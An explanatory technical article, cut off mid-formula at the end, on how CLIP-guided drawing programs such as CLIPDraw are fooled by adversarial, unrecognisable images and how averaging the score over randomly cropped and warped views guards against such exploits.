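# Image augmentation as a guard against adversarial drawings in CLIP-guided search

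## How CLIP scores a drawing and why search can fool it

CLIP-guided drawing makes a picture from a text prompt without training a model to draw. A program starts from random strokes or shapes and adjusts them in many small steps to raise the score given by a learned model, called the scorer. Here the scorer is CLIP, a neural network from OpenAI that returns a number for how well an image matches a piece of text. Because the program optimizes only that number, it often ends with marks that CLIP scores highly but people cannot recognise. An exploit is a feature of a drawing that raises the score without making the drawing a better answer to the prompt for a human viewer.

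The usual guard is augmentation, in which the program scores many randomly cropped and warped copies of the drawing and tries to raise their average score. The same problem occurs outside art, because developers train chat assistants and other AI systems against reward models, which are also learned scorers, and a search can find exploits in those too. Drawings make the problem easy to study because anyone can see whether the output is a cat.

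### From image and text to a number

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. The two vectors have the same length (512 in the version that the drawing programs below use), so a program can compare an image directly with a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs, about a billion combinations, then adjusted the encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the false ones.

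The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image x with vector g(x) and a caption c with vector f(c), the score is

s(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖f(c)‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions, and doubling every entry of either vector doesn't change it. If vectors had only three entries, a prompt with the vector (2, 1, 2) and a drawing with the vector (1, 2, 2) would both have length 3, and the drawing would score (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or about 0.89. If the drawing's last entry were −2 instead, the score would be (2 + 2 − 4) / 9, which is 0.

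Actual scores fall in a much narrower range. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, scored ten famous paintings against their titles. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title and at most 0.20 with any other painting's title. An image of random noise scored up to 0.18, and it matched the title of Klimt's "The Kiss" better than the nine other paintings did. So 0.3 is a very good score, and differences of a few hundredths matter.

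Good matches score no higher than about 0.3 because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They traced it to the encoders' initial state, in which each encoder's outputs fall within their own narrow cone of directions, and to a training objective that keeps the cones apart. Models built like CLIP still have this gap, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026).

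### The CLIPDraw loop

*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) described the best-known program of this kind. Its drawings consist of Bézier curves, which are smooth lines shaped by control points. Each curve has three to five control points, a thickness, a colour and a transparency.

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into a vector. This happens once, since the prompt stays the same throughout.
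2. The program scatters curves at random over a white canvas, 256 of them in the main experiments. The number of curves and control points stays fixed from here on.
3. A renderer converts the curves into a pixel image, the render.
4. The program makes several randomly altered copies of the render, known as views, and passes these to the image encoder in place of the render itself. Augmentation enters here and nowhere else.
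5. The program computes the cosine similarity between each view and the prompt and adds up the results. Dividing by the number of views would give the augmented score, and raising the sum is the same as raising the average.
6. The program works out how the total would respond to a small change in every control point, thickness and colour value, and moves each of them slightly in the direction that raises it.

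Steps 3 to 6 then repeat, 250 times in the main experiments, which takes a minute or two on an ordinary graphics processor.

Step 6 needs a renderer with usable derivatives, which ordinary rendering lacks. A point on the canvas is either inside a stroke or outside it, so a tiny shift of the stroke leaves most points unchanged and flips a few abruptly. Li, Lukáč and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Differentiable Vector Graphics Rasterization for Editing and Learning* that anti-aliasing, the standard smoothing of jagged edges, solves this problem. An anti-aliased pixel takes the average colour of a small area around it, so it changes gradually as the edge of a stroke moves across that area, and the change has a derivative. By the chain rule, the effect of a control point on the score is its effect on the pixels multiplied by the effect of the pixels on the score.

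Renderers have since become far faster. *Bézier Splatting for Fast and Differentiable Vector Graphics Rendering* reports a 150-fold speedup for open curves in the backward pass, which computes the derivatives. Mathur, Marjit and colleagues (2025) still use the basic scheme in *CLIPDraw++*, but with simpler shapes.

Gradient-free search does not use derivatives. *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity* (Tian and Ha, 2021) builds pictures from transparent triangles, each described by ten numbers: six for the corners and four for colour and transparency. A drawing of 50 triangles is therefore a list of 500 numbers. At each step, the algorithm tries random variations of the current list, renders and scores each one, and uses only the scores to estimate which changes will improve the drawing's score. The renderer can therefore be any program, and the scorer can be a model whose inner workings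 the user cannot see. The search requires many scorings, but it can still work well. When Tian and Ha used it to copy a given image with 200 triangles, the result was slightly closer to the original than that of a version that used gradients. They also average the CLIP score over random crops.

### Why a high score can go with an unrecognisable picture

CLIP's training teaches it to score the kinds of images that people post with captions. Other possible images are far more numerous, and training puts almost no constraint on their scores, yet the image encoder returns a vector for any grid of pixels. A drawing program starts with random curves, which are unlike the training images, and changes them guided only by CLIP's score. If most of the high-scoring images near its starting point are unrecognisable, it will usually reach one of those.

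Researchers found a similar problem years before CLIP. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could change a network's classification of a photograph almost at will with pixel changes too small for people to see. They called the altered photographs adversarial examples. Many of these also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images, so the fault was not specific to one network.

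*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an arithmetic explanation of why tiny changes to an image can shift its score so much. A very simple scorer could multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the products. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and every value changes by 0.004, roughly one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.016. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the total rises by 6, nearly 400 times as far. Even if only 60% of the signs match, it rises by 1.2. An enormous number of different changes would therefore raise the score a lot, and almost none of them look like anything. A search that follows the score finds such changes easily, though random noise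 hardly ever produces one.

Real networks are not linear, so the argument holds only if they are close to linear. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls linearity one of the most widely accepted explanations for adversarial examples, but notes that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to them. The cause is not fully settled, and one rival explanation is that networks rely on patterns that do distinguish the categories but are easily disturbed by small changes to the image.

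A drawing program starts from nothing, so fooling images are a closer precedent than adversarial examples, which start from real photographs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They used an evolutionary algorithm to breed images, keeping those that an image classifier labelled most confidently. Against a network that recognised handwritten digits, every run reached 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations, with images that looked like static. Breeding images pixel by pixel worked less well against a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations, though 45 categories passed 99%.

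Nguyen and colleagues then switched to an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition, and median confidence rose to 88% in a quarter as many generations, about the same confidence as real photographs receive. The pictures were still mostly unrecognisable, although the encoding could produce recognisable ones. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had made many with it by choosing the images they liked. When a classifier did the selecting, the encoding produced better fooling images than raw pixels had, which suggests that a better drawing medium alone may not solve the problem. They had also averaged each ImageNet confidence over ten fixed crops of the image, so using a small, unchanging set of crops did not prevent the fooling.

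In their explanation, a classifier learns where to draw the boundaries between categories. The region it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy, and it gives high confidence to any image deep inside that region, however odd. The evolved images therefore needed only the features that set a category apart, such as red stitching on a white background, rather than a whole ball.

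CLIP has the same weakness. Freiberger and colleagues searched for a single image that would score well with all ten of their painting titles. Starting from random pixels and following gradients for 1,000 steps, they produced an unrecognisable image that scored 0.54 or 0.55 with every title, while the genuine paintings scored 0.33 at most. A gradient-free search, which evolved inputs to an image decoder over 18,000 rounds, produced an image that scored 0.32 to 0.38. To two decimal places, this image tied with "Las Meninas" on that painting's title and beat the other nine paintings on theirs. BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of a similar type, were also vulnerable.

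Freiberger and colleagues attribute much of CLIP's vulnerability to the modality gap. If ordinary images can reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with text, unusual images may be able to score higher. They tested this by shifting CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other. Before the shift, one fooling image aimed at 25 ImageNet categories outscored 99.9% of the real photographs in those categories. After the shift, it outscored only 3.2%, but a new search against the shifted model raised the figure to 63%. The gap seems to account for much of the weakness, but shifting the vectors does not fully protect against a search that adapts to the change.

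### Why strokes might help

All of these fooling images came from searches with much finer control over texture than CLIPDraw's. Frans and colleagues knew of the earlier results and chose strokes partly in response, reasoning that a drawing made of curves has to rely on shapes and outlines because it cannot easily produce fine-grained texture. The arithmetic above gives this idea some support. A curve with three to five control points takes 11 to 15 numbers to describe, so 256 curves take between 2,800 and 3,900, compared with 150,528 for the pixels of the image that CLIP receives. Moving one curve changes many pixels together, so the search cannot choose separately whether each pixel's value rises or falls. Using fewer strokes limits the search further, and with 16 the program draws the Eiffel Tower as a few straight lines.

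There are also reasons to doubt that strokes alone are enough to guard against adversarial drawings. A drawing still has a few thousand free numbers, while the digit images that fooled a classifier at 99.99% confidence had only 784 pixels each. Thin, half-transparent strokes can also build up into something close to texture. The PicBreeder comparison suggests that a score-driven search can fail to find recognisable pictures even in a medium well suited to them. Frans and colleagues warn that an image may fit the CLIP objective very closely and still look a mess to a person. They tested whether strokes are enough by running CLIPDraw with augmentation switched off.

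## How the augmented views are made

The augmentation step, which Frans and colleagues switched off for that test, normally gives CLIP eight views of each render, each randomly distorted in a different way. This is meant to force the drawing to stay recognisable under distortion. A real picture of a cat should still score well after some tilting and cropping, but an accidental pattern that scores well undistorted may not.

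### From one render to eight views

CLIPDraw distorts each copy with two operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The first tilts the picture as if in perspective, and the second crops it at random and enlarges the crop to full size. Frans and colleagues name both operations in their paper but don't list the settings. The typical values below come from a short program that Gonsalves (2022) published in *create a gradient image with CLIP*, which applies the same two operations in the same order.

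The perspective warp moves each corner of the render inward by a random amount and stretches the rest of the picture to fit, as if someone had photographed the drawing at an angle. The distortion scale limits how far the corners can move, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (as far as the centre). Gonsalves uses 0.5, so each corner of a 224 by 224 pixel render can move up to 56 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The average move is 28 pixels in each direction, which leaves the drawing covering about 56% of the canvas. Gonsalves fills the gap around it with white instead of PyTorch's default black, so the gap looks like more blank paper around a drawing with a white background. Gonsalves also warps every image, while PyTorch leaves half of them unwarped by default.

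Two settings control the crop. The area range sets how much of the picture the crop keeps, here between 70% and 90%. The aspect ratio, width divided by height, can fall anywhere from 3:4 to 4:3 by default. On a square picture, a crop that keeps 90% of the area can't be more elongated than about 10:9 without running over the edge, so more elongated shapes occur only with smaller crops.

Suppose the program randomly picks a crop with 80% of the picture's area and an aspect ratio of 1.1. The full picture has 50,176 pixels, so the crop has about 40,141. Its width is the square root of 40,141 × 1.1, or about 210 pixels, and its height is the square root of 40,141 / 1.1, or about 191. That leaves 14 spare columns and 33 spare rows, so the crop can sit in 15 × 34 = 510 positions. If it starts 5 pixels from the left and 20 from the top, it cuts off 5 columns on the left, 9 columns on the right, 20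 rows at the top and 13 rows at the bottom.

The program then stretches the crop back to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes everything 6.7% wider and 17% taller. A circle 60 pixels across becomes an oval 64 pixels wide and 70 tall. A dot at column 100, row 100 moves to about column 101, row 94. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2024), which reran the code, identifies CLIPDraw's scorer as ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP that begins by cutting the image into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The stretch moves the dot from the fourth row of squares to the third, so CLIP processes it as part of a different square.

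The program then normalises the pixel values to the scale used in CLIP's training. For each colour channel, it subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. A white pixel, which starts as 1 in red, green and blue, becomes 1.93, 2.07 and 2.15. This step is the same for every view.

CLIP then scores each view against the prompt. With N views, the augmented score of a render x for a prompt c is

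S(x, c) = (1/N) × [s(t₁(x), c) + s(t₂(x), c) + … + s(t_N(x), c)]

where s is CLIP's cosine similarity and t₁ to t_N are the random distortions. Within one step these distortions stay fixed, so the program can trace the effect of every pixel in every view back to the same set of strokes. Then it draws new ones. At a distortion scale of 0.5 there are about 100 trillion possible warps, before any cropping, so the search almost never meets the same view twice. The ten crops in Nguyen and colleagues' fooling experiments, by contrast, stayed the same throughout.

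### Four recipes

Other programs use the same scheme with different alterations. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) searches over the input to an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) does the same with a different generator. CLIPDraw++, the variant of CLIPDraw with simpler shapes, keeps CLIPDraw's two operations but halves the number of views.

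| Program | Described by | Alterations to each view | Views per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDraw | Frans and colleagues | Perspective warp, crop and resize | 8 | 250 |
| CLIPDraw++ | Mathur and colleagues | Perspective warp, crop and resize | 4 | 1,000 |
| VQGAN-CLIP | Crowson and colleagues | Crop, horizontal flip, affine warp, perspective warp, colour jitter, random noise | Many | 400 |
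| FuseDream | Liu and colleagues | Colour change, shift, resize, cutout | Several | 1,000 |

An affine warp shifts, turns, scales or slants the picture but keeps parallel lines parallel. Colour jitter makes small random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Cutout blanks out a random patch of the picture.

Settings also vary between programs. The writer Robin Sloan quotes the code of pixray, another CLIP-guided program, which warps only 70% of its views. Its distortion scale is 0.2, so the corners of a view can move at most two-fifths as far as they can in Gonsalves's program.

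### What each alteration disrupts, and what it can damage

A useful alteration changes something that an exploit depends on but leaves the subject recognisable to people and to CLIP. Liu and colleagues argue that their alterations keep the subject recognisable because CLIP's training images already vary in colour, position and viewpoint. An altered copy of a good drawing should therefore still score well.

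Nearly all the geometric operations disturb pixel alignment. In the earlier arithmetic example, a scorer's output jumped because every tiny pixel change had the same sign as the weight at that pixel. Shifting the picture by one pixel breaks that match. Resizing disrupts the pattern further because it recalculates most pixels as blends of their neighbours, which blurs any pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. Added noise can mask a faint pattern. These changes also remove some fine detail, but only a little from a drawing made of bold strokes and more from one made of hairlines.

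Varying the drawing's size counters textures that raise the score at only one scale. In Gonsalves's program, the warp shrinks the drawing to about 75% of its width on average and the crop enlarges it by about 12%, so a typical view shows the drawing somewhat smaller than the original.

Crops, shifts and cutout all make it risky for a drawing's score to depend mostly on one place, such as a patch near the edge, because some views will lack that patch. Some views may also lack the subject. Crowson and colleagues acknowledge that a crop could remove an important object, but report that this caused no problems in practice. This is plausible for crops that keep at least 70% of the area, because they always include the central 100 by 100 pixels of the warped picture. *Vision augmentation*, a documentation page for the programming library fastai, gives a much smaller default minimum of 8% of the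 area, which on this canvas is a square about 63 pixels wide. Many views of that size would miss a cat in the middle of the page, and the easiest way to raise the average score might be to draw small cats everywhere.

Colour jitter is meant to block exploits that need an exact shade. Gonsalves varies hue by up to a tenth of the colour wheel in either direction, enough to turn red into orange. This could hurt results for prompts that name a colour, such as Liu and colleagues' "a photo of a blue dog". CLIPDraw doesn't alter colours when it makes its augmented views, so a score gain from an exact shade can persist across all eight. CLIPDraw++ also leaves out colour jitter, but this matters less because the search can't change the colour of its strokes.

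Horizontal flips remove dependence on left and right, but they also mirror lettering. Perspective warps distort regular shapes, so if the prompt is for a perfect circle, the augmented views will contain ovals.

Crowson and colleagues compared pictures made with no augmentation, with each alteration alone and with the full set. In their judgement, affine warps reduced clutter and unwanted duplicates of the subject, perspective warps made three-dimensional shapes more consistent, and noise separated the foreground from the background more cleanly. They based these conclusions on example pictures and report no measurements for them.

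### Does the choice matter?

In the 2021 version of their paper, Frans and colleagues wrote that a more robust augmentation might exist and left the search for it to others. By the 2022 conference version, they had tried several and reported that the choice did not noticeably affect the drawings. They leave the details to an appendix. Because the main text doesn't include the list of augmentations they compared or how they judged the results, the remark is weak evidence by itself.

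It is also compatible with what Crowson and colleagues saw. An image generator can produce detailed scenes with depth, where a perspective warp has something to correct. A few hundred curves on a white page leave less to correct. If most geometric alterations disturb pixel alignment, as they should, swapping one for another may change little as long as at least one is present.

The remark concerns which alterations to use, not whether to use any. An earlier project, VectorAscent, had already combined CLIP with the same differentiable renderer. In a blog post about CLIPDraw, Frans named augmentation as the key difference between the two projects and said it seemed to make the drawings more consistent.

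### Removing strokes at random

All of these alterations change the rendered picture. CLIPDraw++ also perturbs the drawing itself, using a technique Mathur and colleagues call primitive-level dropout. The name comes from dropout in neural networks, which switches off random units during training so that the others don't rely on them too much.

At each step the program removes each stroke independently with probability P. It renders what is left, makes the four views, scores them and adjusts the strokes. It then restores the missing strokes, and at the next step it removes a new random set. All four views within a step lack the same strokes, but each view has its own warp and crop.

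CLIPDraw++ samples 32 points from a map of where the subject should go and places three shapes in each 32-pixel square that contains at least one of those points, so a drawing starts with at most 96 shapes. If the probability of dropping each shape is P = 0.05, about five of the 96 are left out at any step.

Mathur and colleagues introduced dropout to get rid of stray marks. The program starts with more strokes than the picture needs, to be sure of having enough. Once some strokes depict the subject, the score doesn't force the rest to depict anything, so they can stay on the canvas as clutter. Mathur and colleagues argue that if any stroke may be dropped, every remaining stroke has to contribute.

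Dropout should also weaken exploits that depend on many strokes, though they didn't test it for this. If a pattern scores well only when 20 particular strokes are all present, then with P = 0.05 it is intact in 0.95²⁰ of the steps, or about 36%. A pattern that needs 50 strokes is intact in only 8%. A drawing of a cat degrades more gently because it is still recognisable without one whisker. However, dropout offers almost no protection against an exploit that depends on a single stroke, which stays intact in 95% of the steps.

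CLIPDraw++ compares drawings made at dropout rates of P = 0, 0.05 and 0.1. Those at 0.05 were generally cleaner and more complete than those without dropout. At 0.1 some drawings lost parts of their structure, but the prompts "eggnog" and "caravan" came out better, so the best rate depends on the prompt. Drawings made with dropout also looked better and had higher CLIP scores than drawings made by adding strokes gradually. The CLIP score is weak evidence here because the search optimized a score from the same kind of model. CLIPDraw++ uses its four views throughout, so the comparisons don't show whether dropout could replace them.

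### The cost in encoder passes

Augmentation is easy to program, and its main drawback is the extra computing time. CLIPDraw renders the drawing once per step, however many views it makes. Each view needs its own pass through the image encoder and, in a gradient-based search, a backward pass to compute the derivatives. Eight views over 250 steps require 2,000 passes in each direction, compared with 250 without augmentation. The run takes less than eight times as long because a graphics processor handles the views as a batch and the rendering time stays the same.

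CLIPDraw++ uses half as many views but four times as many steps, for a total of 4,000 passes. A run takes about two minutes on a single graphics card. Mathur and colleagues say the subject has emerged by step 500, after 2,000 passes, and that the second half of the run mainly refines the drawing and removes noise.

Memory can be the tighter limit, because the program has to keep the encoder's intermediate results for every view in the batch to compute derivatives. Sloan reports that the notebooks for these programs treat the number of views as a main factor in both quality and memory use. Crowson and colleagues kept VQGAN-CLIP under 11 gigabytes so that it would fit on a K80, the largest graphics card that was easy to get with a free Google Colaboratory account. In their tests, a picture took about 16 minutes on a K80 and about three on a V100.

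Gradient-free search avoids the backward pass but scores many candidates at every step, and each extra view adds another evaluation for every candidate. This is why Liu and colleagues found a gradient-based optimizer to be about 20 times faster than BasinCMA, a gradient-free method. Their own program computes the augmented score of 10,000 random points to choose where to begin, then searches for 1,000 steps. Scoring the starting points takes about 100 seconds, and the search takes 80.

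Scoring a finished drawing takes far less computation than searching for one, because it happens only once and needs no derivatives. Frans and colleagues could therefore use 64 views per drawing when they compared final scores, eight times as many as CLIPDraw uses at each step of the search.

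## What averaging over views does to an exploit

At each step, CLIPDraw scores eight views of the drawing, a small sample of the views it could have generated. In effect, it optimizes the average score over all those possible views. A feature of the drawing adds much to that average only if it raises the score on many views, or raises it a great deal on a few.

### The expected score and its gradient

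Liu and colleagues wrote this average as an expectation, which they call AugCLIP. For a render x and a prompt c,

S*(x, c) = E[s(t(x), c)]

where s is the CLIP score as before and E is the average over every alteration t that the program might draw, weighted by its probability. The augmented score from N views is an estimate of S*. It is right on average for any N, and more views make it more precise.

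A gradient-based search also needs the derivative of S*. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, a fact that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies to randomly altered images, so the program can differentiate each view separately:

∇S*(x, c) = E[Jₜᵀ ∇s(t(x), c)]

Here ∇s lists the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel of the view, and Jₜᵀ converts that list into derivatives for the pixels of the render. If enlarging a crop makes one view pixel from 70% of a render pixel and 30% of its neighbour, a derivative of 2 at the view pixel becomes 1.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Render pixels outside the crop get zero. The program averages the converted lists from all the views, then computes the changes to the strokes.

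This averaging can cancel a fine pattern completely. Suppose the earlier weighted-sum scorer has only a row of eight pixels, with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. The gradient for the unaltered row is +, −, +, − and so on. If another view shifts the row by one pixel, with the end pixel wrapping round, its gradient is −, +, −, + and so on. The two average to zero, so nothing pushes the search towards one-pixel stripes. If the weights are instead four +1s followed by four −1s, the same shift reverses only two entries, and the other six survive the averaging. Averaging over small shifts therefore blurs the gradient, and a coarse pattern survives whether or not it means anything to a person.

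Adding noise to the pixels would not change this scorer's gradient, because the weights stay the same whatever the pixel values are. Real networks aren't linear, so noise has some effect, but shifts seem to do more. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, adjusted pixels to match a prompt about the University of Cambridge. With no alterations they got static. Noise brought out a hint of structure, and adding random shifts produced recognisable buildings.

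### Shared and view-specific parts

Once the program has carried a view's gradient back to the render, we can split it in two:

gᵢ = m + eᵢ

The shared part m is the average gradient over all possible views. The specific part eᵢ is the rest of view i's gradient, so by definition it averages to zero over all possible views. Averaging the gradients from N views leaves m unchanged and replaces eᵢ with the average of the N specific parts.

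If each specific part has length σ, the squared length of their sum is Nσ² plus twice the dot product of every pair. The dot products average to zero if the program draws its views independently, so the sum has a typical length of σ√N. Dividing by N gives the average a typical length of σ/√N.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shared part has length 1 and the specific part has length 10. With one view, the ratio of shared to specific is 0.1. With 8 views, the specific part shrinks to about 3.5 and the ratio rises to 0.28. The ratio reaches 0.8 with 64 views and 1 with 100 views.

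A measurement on a different system gives a similar figure. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, attacked an image classifier that averages its predictions over randomly altered copies of its input. They reduced each entry of the gradient to its sign, +1 or −1, and found a variance of 0.97 between copies. The variance of a ±1 entry is 1 minus the square of its mean, so the part shared between copies made up about 3% of the squared length, which implies a ratio of about 0.18 for a single view. Their alterations included blurs, swirls and edge filters, which are much harsher than CLIPDraw's crops and warps, so CLIPDraw's ratio may well be higher.

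A programming mistake can remove the independence this calculation needs. According to *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), PyTorch's default augmentations apply the same alteration to every image in a batch. A program that stacked eight copies of a render and altered the stack in one call would therefore get eight identical views, and averaging them would have no more effect than using one. The stroke dropout in CLIPDraw++ has a milder version of this problem. All four views lack the same strokes, so averaging them can't cancel the effect of the missing strokes.

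An exploit that works in nearly every view belongs to the shared part, along with whatever makes the drawing look more like a cat. The specific part also isn't always an exploit. If a crop cuts off the cat's ears, the specific part for that view may push towards a new pair of ears lower down, which would clutter the drawing but is hardly an adversarial pattern.

### Fresh views and fixed views

The number of views per step matters less than these ratios suggest, because CLIPDraw samples new views at every step. The shared part pushes the drawing in the same direction each time, so its total effect over T steps grows in proportion to T. The specific parts push in different directions and partly cancel, so their total grows only as √T. T steps with N new views each therefore suppress the specific part about as well as a single step with NT views would.

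If the program drew its views once and reused them, the specific part would be the same at every step. It would then build up as fast as the shared part, and a longer run would not improve the ratio. With the illustrative lengths of 1 and 10, the ratios are:

| Views per step | When the program draws them | Ratio after 1 step | Ratio after 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fresh at every step | 0.10 | 1.6 |
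| 8 | Fresh at every step | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| 8 | Once, then reused | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 64 | Once, then reused | 0.80 | 0.80 |

By the end of the run, one fresh view per step has done better than 64 fixed views, with one sixty-fourth as many encoder passes.

This calculation treats the gradient as constant, but in practice it changes as the drawing changes. The last few steps can also leave view-specific marks, because too few steps remain to undo them. Momentum helps because it moves the drawing by a running average of recent gradients. Crowson and colleagues use an optimizer called Adam, set so that each gradient counts 90% as much as the one after it. For noise that is independent between steps, this is roughly equivalent to averaging over 19 steps.

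The theory of noisy optimization also suggests that taking more steps can substitute for averaging more views per step. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems, in which the error after T steps is of order 1/T + σ/√T, where σ here is the spread of each step's averaged gradient. More views per step reduce σ, while more steps reduce both terms. CLIP's score is not convex, so the result is only a guide, but their experiments are consistent with it. Doubling the views per step from 10 to 20 lowered the classifier's accuracy under their strongest listed attack by 3 percentage points, and quadrupling the steps from 200 to 800 lowered it by 12.

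The search can also overfit a fixed set of views. A CLIPDraw drawing has about 3,000 adjustable numbers, and eight fixed views supply only eight scores, which leaves plenty of room for marks that work only in those eight placements. Sitawarin and colleagues describe this as a problem of transfer, since what the search finds on the views it has sampled must also work on views it has not. Sampling new views at every step tests the drawing on alterations that earlier steps could not have fitted.

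Reusing some views can be a reasonable compromise when new ones take a lot of computation to produce. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) searched for surface patterns that would make a classifier mislabel three-dimensional objects, and each new viewpoint took extra computation. They averaged over 40 views at a time and reused up to 80% of them at the next step, so at least 8 were always new. Even with only 8 new views at each step after the first, 250 steps would involve 2,032 different views. CLIPDraw has little to gain from reuse, because making a crop takes almost no computation and the encoder has to process every view again whenever the drawing changes.

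### What the average still rewards

Suppose a narrow exploit raises the score by 0.20 on 5% of views, and a broad exploit raises it by 0.05 on 90% of views. The narrow exploit adds four times as much on a view where both work, but it raises the average by only 0.01, while the broad one raises it by 0.045. Averaging therefore favors exploits that work across many views.

Averaging also doesn't penalise the narrow exploit, which still raises the average a little. Twenty narrow exploits, each working on a different 5% of views, would together raise it by the full 0.20. A picture made of free pixels may have room for that many, and a drawing made of a few hundred curves probably has less room. Small samples also make narrow exploits harder to build. With eight views per step, the narrow exploit works on none of them in 66% of steps, and during those steps other changes to the drawing can damage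 it without lowering the score.

Experiments with free pixels suggest that CLIP rewards some meaningless patterns in almost every view. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports a run with 32 independently altered views at each of 1,000 steps. Ordinary CLIP produced interpretable images, but they had significantly more fine-grained noise than images made with versions of CLIP that resist adversarial changes. With the illustrative numbers, the shared part would be about 18 times as large as the specific part over 32,000 fresh views. Some of the noise could be left over from the last few steps, but much of it is probably in the shared part, which more views would not remove.

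The result also depends on what the search can draw easily. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used 32 views per step, shifting each by up to 56 pixels and adding noise, and averaged the gradients from three CLIP models. When they adjusted pixels directly, the pictures had some structure but were not coherent. They got coherent pictures by building each image as a sum of layers at resolutions from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, which makes broad changes easy for the search. Drawing with strokes may help in a similar way.

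### Fewer exploits or less noise?

Liu and colleagues argue, with two case studies, that an exploit must fool CLIP on most of the altered views at once, which is much harder than fooling it on one image. Their formula averages the views' scores, so it does not strictly require this. An exploit can raise the average by 0.1 by adding 0.1 to every view's score or 0.3 to a third of them. But CLIP's scores have a limited range in practice. The fooling images that Freiberger and colleagues made reached about 0.55, against about 0.3 for a good match, so an exploit can't add much more than 0.3 to a typical view's score. A large rise in the average therefore requires raising the scores of many views, and the argument is roughly right for CLIP. It would be weaker for a scorer whose output has no upper limit. Fort and Lakshminarayanan warn that one extreme output can decide the result when several classifiers'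 raw outputs are averaged.

Fooling a model on most views of an image is harder than fooling it on one, but quite possible. Athalye and colleagues made small changes to 1,000 photographs, optimising the average result over random rotations, shifts, rescalings, brightness changes and noise. A classifier then chose the intended wrong category on 96.4% of random views, on average. Covering a wider range of alterations generally required larger changes to the image. This limits an attacker who must keep the changes invisible, but a drawing program doesn't have to hide its changes.

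Liu and colleagues also say that averaging makes the score smoother and therefore harder to attack. They cite work on randomized smoothing, a method that averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of an image to guarantee that small changes won't alter the answer. The method normally trains the classifier on noisy images and may average a thousand predictions, so a CLIPDraw run with eight views and an unmodified CLIP doesn't have this guarantee.

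Averaging can also help an attacker by smoothing the score. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) studied a classifier that randomly alters its input. With a single random draw, the classifier's score had so many sharp peaks and dips that gradients were a poor guide. Averaging many draws smoothed the score and made the attack stronger, with no consistent gain beyond about 100 draws per step. *DRIFT* (2025) found the same pattern with another randomised defence: increasing the views per step from 5 to 10 to 20 strengthened the attack at every size of change tested. Averaging flattens narrow peaks, but it also makes broad ones easier for the search to climb reliably, including those that are exploits.

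Crowson and colleagues instead say that gradients from a single image are noisy, and that averaging over altered copies reduces the variance of each update because the meaning of a picture mostly survives the alterations. This can explain why many random views work better than one, but not fully why random views work better than none. A program that scores the unaltered render gets exactly the same gradient every time it scores the same drawing, so there is no random variation to reduce. The gradient is "noisy" only in the sense that much of it has little to do with the prompt. Averaging can reduce that irrelevant part only when random alterations make it differ from view to view.

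The two explanations are compatible because the choice of alterations determines which score the search optimizes, while the number of views determines how accurately each step follows that score. *StyleCLIPDraw* (2022), a version of CLIPDraw that also controls artistic style, gives both reasons, noting that searches exploit minor flaws in CLIP and that random crops and perspective warps stabilise the optimization.

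The two explanations predict different results for fixed views. If augmentation helps only by reducing noise, 64 fixed views should work about as well as 64 fresh ones, and a single fresh view per step should work badly. If it helps mainly by changing the score that the search tries to raise, a long run with one fresh view per step should produce recognisable drawings, while a fixed set should eventually fail. Crowson and colleagues' comparison pictures vary the kinds of alteration, so they don't settle the question. Nguyen and colleagues' ten fixed crops did not prevent fooling images, which favours the second explanation, though the scorer there was a classifier and not CLIP.

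### Mean or minimum

If broad exploits can raise the mean, an obvious alternative is to raise the lowest score among the views. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, give a formula that covers both options and everything in between. In terms of a score to be raised, the search maximises the smallest value that the following expression can take:

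w₁s₁ + … + w_N s_N + (γ/2) × [(w₁ − 1/N)² + … + (w_N − 1/N)²]

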